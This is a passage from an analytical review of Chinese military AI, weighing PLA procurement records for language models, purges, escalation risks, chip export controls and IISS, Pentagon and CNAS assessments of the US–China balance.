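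These documents make AI-enabled command look less distant than it does in Nouwens's chapter, because some PLA units are trying to buy parts of it. But most of the projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues interpret them as experiments and prototypes, and found no requests for major weapons. They also say they cannot tell whether the requests produced anything that worked. The centre's earlier study found 2,857 contract awards for the same two years, but the gap between requests and awards is not a failure rate, since a published request need not lead to a published award.

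In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models. It mainly concerns their use by American companies, but the committees also looked at PLA procurement records. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), these included:

- an October 2024 notice for a military office network that could run GLM, a family of language models from the Chinese company Zhipu;
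- a January 2026 request for servers for a command system, able to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen;
- a notice dated 10 July that specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise attacking and defending computer networks.

The last notice requested help with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They also reported that people linked to a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

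Some news coverage claimed more than the records showed. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reported that the PLA was "actively using" the models for cyber training, although the notices it described were requests. The PLA may well be using them, since anyone can download DeepSeek or Qwen and run them on a private network. But a language model that summarizes reports or writes code for a headquarters is much simpler than a command brain.

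### Would corruption push Xi towards AI command?

In one of three conditional conclusions for policymakers, Nouwens suggests that if corruption among senior officers continues, China's leaders could turn to AI-enabled command to overcome possible disloyalty. The corruption cases have continued, and in January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department. Xi and a career discipline inspector were then the only members left on the commission that commands the PLA.

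Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that Xi's distrust of his own army is behind both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI. Lim also found that the *PLA Daily* keeps promising that humans will remain in command. Among more than 145,000 of its articles, the number explicitly stating that a human commander has the last word when AI is involved rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

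The newspaper's AI-related articles also rose, from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, so the rate of assertions grew less sharply, from about 4.7 to 6.1 per 100 such articles. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, nearly matching the growth in assertions. Lim counted keywords and nearby phrases, including "human-in-the-loop", and warns that the results measure how often the newspaper uses certain language rather than what each article means.

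Lim treats the repeated message as an institutional commitment, because the *PLA Daily* publishes nothing without authorization. But it also published the 2019 proposal to let machines choose targets and dismiss campaign commanders. The PLA's official line clearly favours human authority, but its writers have some room to imagine alternatives.

None of this shows that Xi wants AI because his generals are corrupt. PLA writers were already discussing intelligent command in 2017, and Probasco and colleagues link the interest in decision-support software to doubts about officers' competence rather than their loyalty. Greater central control would suit Xi. SWP's *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (2025) describes how he has concentrated decisions in his own hands even though PLA doctrine calls for commanders to use their initiative. But even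 with AI, he would still depend on officers to choose the suppliers, maintain the system and enter much of its data, and they could enter false information about their units' readiness.

### Is civilian AI a good guide to the PLA's progress?

Nouwens also proposed using civilian decision-making software as a sign of what the PLA might soon have. The PLA's requests for language models partly support this idea. It was asking for GLM by October 2024 and for DeepSeek's models by the end of that year, before DeepSeek became famous abroad in January 2025. For software that anyone can download, the delay between civilian success and military interest may be only months.

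ChinaTechNews reports that the military also looked at AI for writing medical records and supporting clinical decisions, so the hospital software in Nouwens's example has a direct military customer. A military hospital can use such software almost unchanged, but a missile brigade would need secret data, secure links to its sensors and officers willing to trust the results. Civilian progress is little evidence of any of these.

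### Would AI command make escalation more likely?

Nouwens also warns that AI-enabled command would probably increase the risk of escalation, because others would not understand how the PLA reached its decisions or what data it had used. Probasco and colleagues share this concern. They argue that if Chinese leaders relied on software to read foreign news and military movements, American officials would no longer know how their signals would be interpreted. The Americans might send a ship as a warning, and a program trained on poor examples might classify it as preparation for an attack.

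Speed adds to the danger, since leaders would have less time to notice a mistake. But AI could also prevent some crises, for example by identifying an approaching aircraft as an airliner when a tired radar operator would have got it wrong. Whether AI makes crises more or less likely depends largely on which decisions the PLA lets machines make without human approval. The *PLA Daily*'s promises about human commanders are only limited reassurance, because the PLA could break those promises in a war if people proved too slow.

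## How does the IISS weigh China against the United States and against US claims?

The institute's fullest comparison of Chinese and American military AI is in its 2023 paper by Soare and colleagues. They judged that the United States was ahead, China was catching up, and both were well ahead of France, Germany and the United Kingdom. They had better evidence for the ranking than for the claim that China was catching up.

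### Two budgets that do not compare

According to Soare and colleagues, the Pentagon planned to spend $14 billion on AI between the 2016 and 2025 fiscal years and had more than 685 AI projects, some of them part of major weapons programmes such as the MQ-9 drone. In their China chapter, they write that no specific estimates of military AI spending are available. They instead cite Acharya and Arnold's estimate of a few billion dollars for public AI research in 2018, made with only low to moderate confidence.

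The ratio of the two figures would be meaningless because the American one covers ten years of military plans, while the Chinese one covers one year of public research for any purpose. The project count doesn't help either, because a project can be anything from a small trial to part of a drone programme, and nobody has a Chinese count to compare it with.

Elsewhere in the paper, the authors do give some outside estimates of Chinese military AI spending. They also give several other American figures:

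| Country | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| United States | AI in the Pentagon's research and testing budget, fiscal 2023 | about $875 million |
| United States | CSET's estimate of Pentagon AI spending, fiscal 2018–20 | $3.9 billion a year |
| United States | AI and autonomy across all defence bodies, estimated by the data company Govini | up to $50 billion |
| China | Military AI, range of outside estimates | $300 million to $2.7 billion |

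The American figures alone differ by a factor of more than fifty, probably because analysts disagree about what to count. One might count only the software in an aircraft, at about a million dollars, while another counts the whole aircraft. CSET's estimate implies that the Pentagon spent $11.6 billion in three years, which would be most of the $14 billion planned for ten years.

Soare and colleagues also compare the two countries directly, estimating annual spending on military AI research at $0.3–1.6 billion for China and $0.8–2.5 billion for the United States. Taken at face value, these ranges mean China could be spending anywhere from an eighth as much as the United States to twice as much. But the Chinese range uses data from 2020 and the American one data from 2022, and a dollar buys more of a programmer's time in China than in the United States.

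One of their figures for China is wrong. They write that in 2017 China pledged to invest 1 trillion renminbi in AI by 2030, or about $11.4 billion a year. That sum was the State Council's target for the size of the AI industry, not a promise of government spending. They describe the target correctly in their China chapter.

### What slows the Pentagon down

Soare and colleagues blame the Pentagon's organization more than its budget. The army, navy and air force compete for money and guard their own programmes. When the Pentagon decided to connect its sensors and weapons across all the services, each service started building its own version of the network. Even the F-22 and F-35 fighters cannot share information with each other, because their data links are incompatible. Such problems delayed the air force's network and added $600 million to its cost by the end of 2022, before it had delivered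 anything to its users.

The Pentagon also still budgets through a process from the 1960s, which suited ships and tanks with predictable production schedules. Software needs constant changes, but until recently officials bought it under the same rules as hardware. Contractors have little reason to object, because they make more money by owning a whole system than by building one that a rival's software could plug into.

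China has similar problems, including incompatible systems and protected state suppliers. The list of American problems is longer partly because the United States is more open about them. American auditors publish detailed accounts of the Pentagon's failures, but there is too little public information to judge how China develops military software, as Soare and colleagues concede in a note.

The IISS also has firmer evidence that the United States uses its AI. The Pentagon had installed AI-assisted defences against drones at bases around the world. Before Project Maven, 99 per cent of the video from a typical Predator or Reaper drone mission was wasted because analysts could not watch it all. The evidence for China was little more than air-show displays and a few reports of local experiments. This supports the IISS's ranking, although China may be keeping equally useful systems secret.

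### Is China closing the gap?

In their summary, Soare and colleagues predict that China's investment "will narrow the West's military-power advantage", and elsewhere they write that the margin is "rapidly narrowing". But in the China chapter they call the PLA's integration of AI "limited". They add that without advanced chips made in China, further progress towards an intelligentized force will become "less realistic".

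China can narrow the gap with the United States while its own integration is still limited. Suppose the United States has connected 40 of its 100 most important weapons to a shared network and China has connected 10 of its 100. If a year later the numbers are 45 and 20, the gap has shrunk from 30 to 25, but 80 of China's 100 are still unconnected.

Showing that the gap is narrowing rapidly would require measurements from at least two dates, and the paper has none for the PLA. It instead cites China's large funds, growing industrial base and determined leaders, which make some narrowing likely but do not justify "rapidly". The paper also concludes that the American advantage is "increasingly confined to discrete areas", but the areas it lists (finance, technology, organization and adoption) cover most of what an army needs to use AI.

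Soare and colleagues' warning about chips is harder to reconcile with the summary. If China could neither make nor buy the chips it needed, it should fall further behind. Both statements can be true only if the PLA can make substantial progress with older chips or if China gets around the American controls. They do not say which they expected.

### The chip forecast since 2022

On 7 October 2022, the United States banned American companies from exporting technology, software and equipment that China could use to produce advanced computing chips and supercomputers, and required American citizens to get a licence before helping certain Chinese chip companies. The rules also affected foreign manufacturers, such as ASML in the Netherlands. Soare and colleagues thought the rules were meant to freeze China's military and civilian high-tech industries permanently at their existing level.

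China was vulnerable because it had imported $432 billion worth of semiconductors in 2021. Its factories made plenty of chips at 24 nanometres and above (smaller numbers generally mean more advanced chips) but were still some way from producing the most advanced ones. The main state chip fund had 343 billion renminbi, about $50 billion, and was under investigation for corruption. According to the paper, the effect of the controls would depend on how well the United States and other countries enforced them.

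That caveat was important. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), limited access to AI chips still constrained China's AI industry in 2024, but Chinese companies had found ways to reduce the damage:

- DeepSeek and its parent company stockpiled about 50,000 Nvidia chips, and its researchers worked out how to get more from older ones.
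- Huawei used shell companies to obtain about two million processor components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.
- The government put another $47.5 billion into the domestic industry in May 2024, while state institutions sought foreign engineers and designs by legal and illegal means.

Huawei's founder says a coalition of Chinese companies aims to bring 70 per cent of the necessary supply chain into China by 2028, but the remaining 30 per cent could include the hardest parts.

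Chinese language models improved despite the shortage. The U.S. Department of Defense reports that they narrowed the gap with the leading American models in 2024. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimates from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese "open-weight" model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a longer lag in cybersecurity, which is closer to military work. Neither comparison includes the stronger models that American companies have not released.

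So China's civilian AI has advanced since 2022 despite the controls. But Soare and colleagues' forecast was about the PLA, and a model's benchmark score doesn't measure military capability. Better models do not give the PLA the connected systems and combat data it lacks.

The effect of the controls should also vary with the task. A drone can recognize ships with a fairly modest chip, but training a leading language model takes thousands of advanced ones. If the PLA wants a command system that runs large models for a whole theatre of war, a chip shortage could still hold it back. The U.S. Department of Defense shares the institute's view that advanced chips are fundamental to an intelligentized force. The forecast was too pessimistic about Chinese technology in general, but there is not enough evidence to judge whether it was right about the PLA.

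### How far the Pentagon agrees

The Pentagon's annual China report, published in December 2025, is closer to the IISS's view than its executive summary suggests. In the summary, officials write that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military technology, including AI. But in the chapter on industry, they describe the AI features shown at Zhuhai in 2024 as either aspirational or modest. Most of the unmanned systems China advertised still needed people to programme fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions. The officials add that the PLA is still working out its theory and doctrine for intelligentized war.

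Soare and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in 2023, as did Nouwens in 2025. Their agreement with the Pentagon is some evidence for that conclusion because the Pentagon also has secret intelligence, although its published comments on these systems are mostly about what Chinese companies advertised.

The IISS is more cautious than the U.S. Department of Defense about military-civil fusion. The department lists conferences, research funds, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks through which the PLA seeks "robust, continuous support" from civilian AI researchers. The list shows that these channels exist, but it doesn't measure how much useful technology passes through them. The department also says espionage is probably central to fusion, whereas Soare and colleagues stress how hard it is for China to turn foreign designs into working weapons. The IISS and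 the department agree about state-owned defence firms, which the department says dominate the sector and have little reason to become more efficient because they lack competition.

The department's boldest claim is that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Later in the same document, officials acknowledge that China has not published significant requirements for its 2027 goals, and they use "likely" when explaining what those goals demand. Soare and colleagues do not discuss Taiwan in their China chapter, so their paper neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

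The Pentagon's tone also depends on who is in office. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that this edition highlighted President Trump's efforts to stabilize relations, whereas recent ones had emphasized the challenge of China's military build-up. A milder report one year is therefore weak evidence that the threat has lessened.

### Must Chinese companies share everything with the PLA?

Senior American officials have made much stronger claims about fusion. Vice President Mike Pence said that companies in China, including foreign ones, "must share their technologies with the Chinese military" by law and presidential order. In January 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Chinese companies and researchers had to do so "under penalty of law".

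No such law exists, according to CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021). The investor Peter Thiel had made a similar claim about China's constitution, but he appears to have confused it with the Communist Party's. The party added fusion to its constitution in 2017, among the strategies for its members to carry out. China's legislature had been considering a law to promote fusion since 2012 but had not passed one. Other laws do oblige citizens and companies to support national security, in terms so vague that officials could use them to demand almost anything.

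CNAS accepts that the party could force a company to hand over a particular invention without any law. It argues more convincingly that force would not produce the cooperation that fusion needs. A modern weapon can have tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers, and the state cannot coerce them all into working well together. Companies also resist in small ways. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it gave them printouts, which are much harder to analyse than digital files.

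CNAS cites Chinese experts who estimated that only 2 per cent of the country's private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. The figure is old, and the later contract data shows that many small private firms do sell to the PLA, but selling software to the PLA is very different from being required to give it away.

Soare and colleagues do not examine the legal question. Their account of monopolies and bureaucratic obstacles fits CNAS's view better than Pence's, since the PLA would have less need to reform how it buys technology if it could take whatever it wanted. In 2018, Nouwens and Legarda reported that the party had placed committees in more than 35 large technology companies to keep the companies' aims in line with its own. The committees are evidence of political influence, but not of a duty to give the PLA everything.

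Elsa Kania, a co-author of the CNAS paper, told a US commission two years later that fusion was a "consequential component" of China's plan to overtake the United States (Kania 2023, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*). This testimony is consistent with the earlier criticism, because a policy can be important, and do harm, without working as its critics in Washington describe.

### Other assessments of the balance

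In *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021), the IISS ranked the United States alone in the top tier for cyber capabilities and China in the second tier, as the country best placed to move up. The study covers areas such as intelligence, security and offensive cyber operations, so it is only indirect evidence about military AI.

In November 2026, the American think tank CSIS published *Peace Disease*, a study of how well the PLA could fight. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) drew partly on interviews with military personnel from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA directly. They found that China had improved in almost every area, but they expected it to struggle with joint operations and thought it could have serious trouble attacking targets it had not planned for. They also warned that its dual command system, in which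 a political commissar shares authority with the military commander, could slow decisions in battle.

These are some of the problems that PLA writers hope AI will solve. Better software could help find an unexpected target, but it would not settle a dispute between a commander and a commissar. Corruption could also make the software less reliable. Jones and colleagues mention falsified training certificates and maintenance records, and a program that relied on them would overestimate how ready units were to fight.

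The study supports the IISS's caution about the PLA, but it is not a neutral measure of the military balance. Jones and colleagues set out to examine China's weaknesses because they thought other analysts focused too much on its strengths, and they note that any military, including America's, would face serious difficulties in a war between major powers.

The Australian Lowy Institute's Asia Power Index is broader, comparing 27 countries and territories on 131 indicators, including economic strength and diplomatic influence. *報告：美國對華在亞洲的軍事與影響力優勢已降至最低* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives the 2026 military capability scores as 87.4 for the United States and 72.1 for China. Ng (2026) reported on 4 December, in *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia*, that this gap is the smallest since the index began in 2018.

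This fits the IISS's claim that China is narrowing the gap, but the cause may not be Chinese progress in AI. *China narrows US lead in Asia power index* (Shen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that Lowy attributed the change in the overall balance "more to Washington's missteps than Beijing's advances". The American military lead shrank because war had depleted US weapons stockpiles and US forces had shifted their focus to the Middle East. The PLA could have gained on the United States this way without improving its software.
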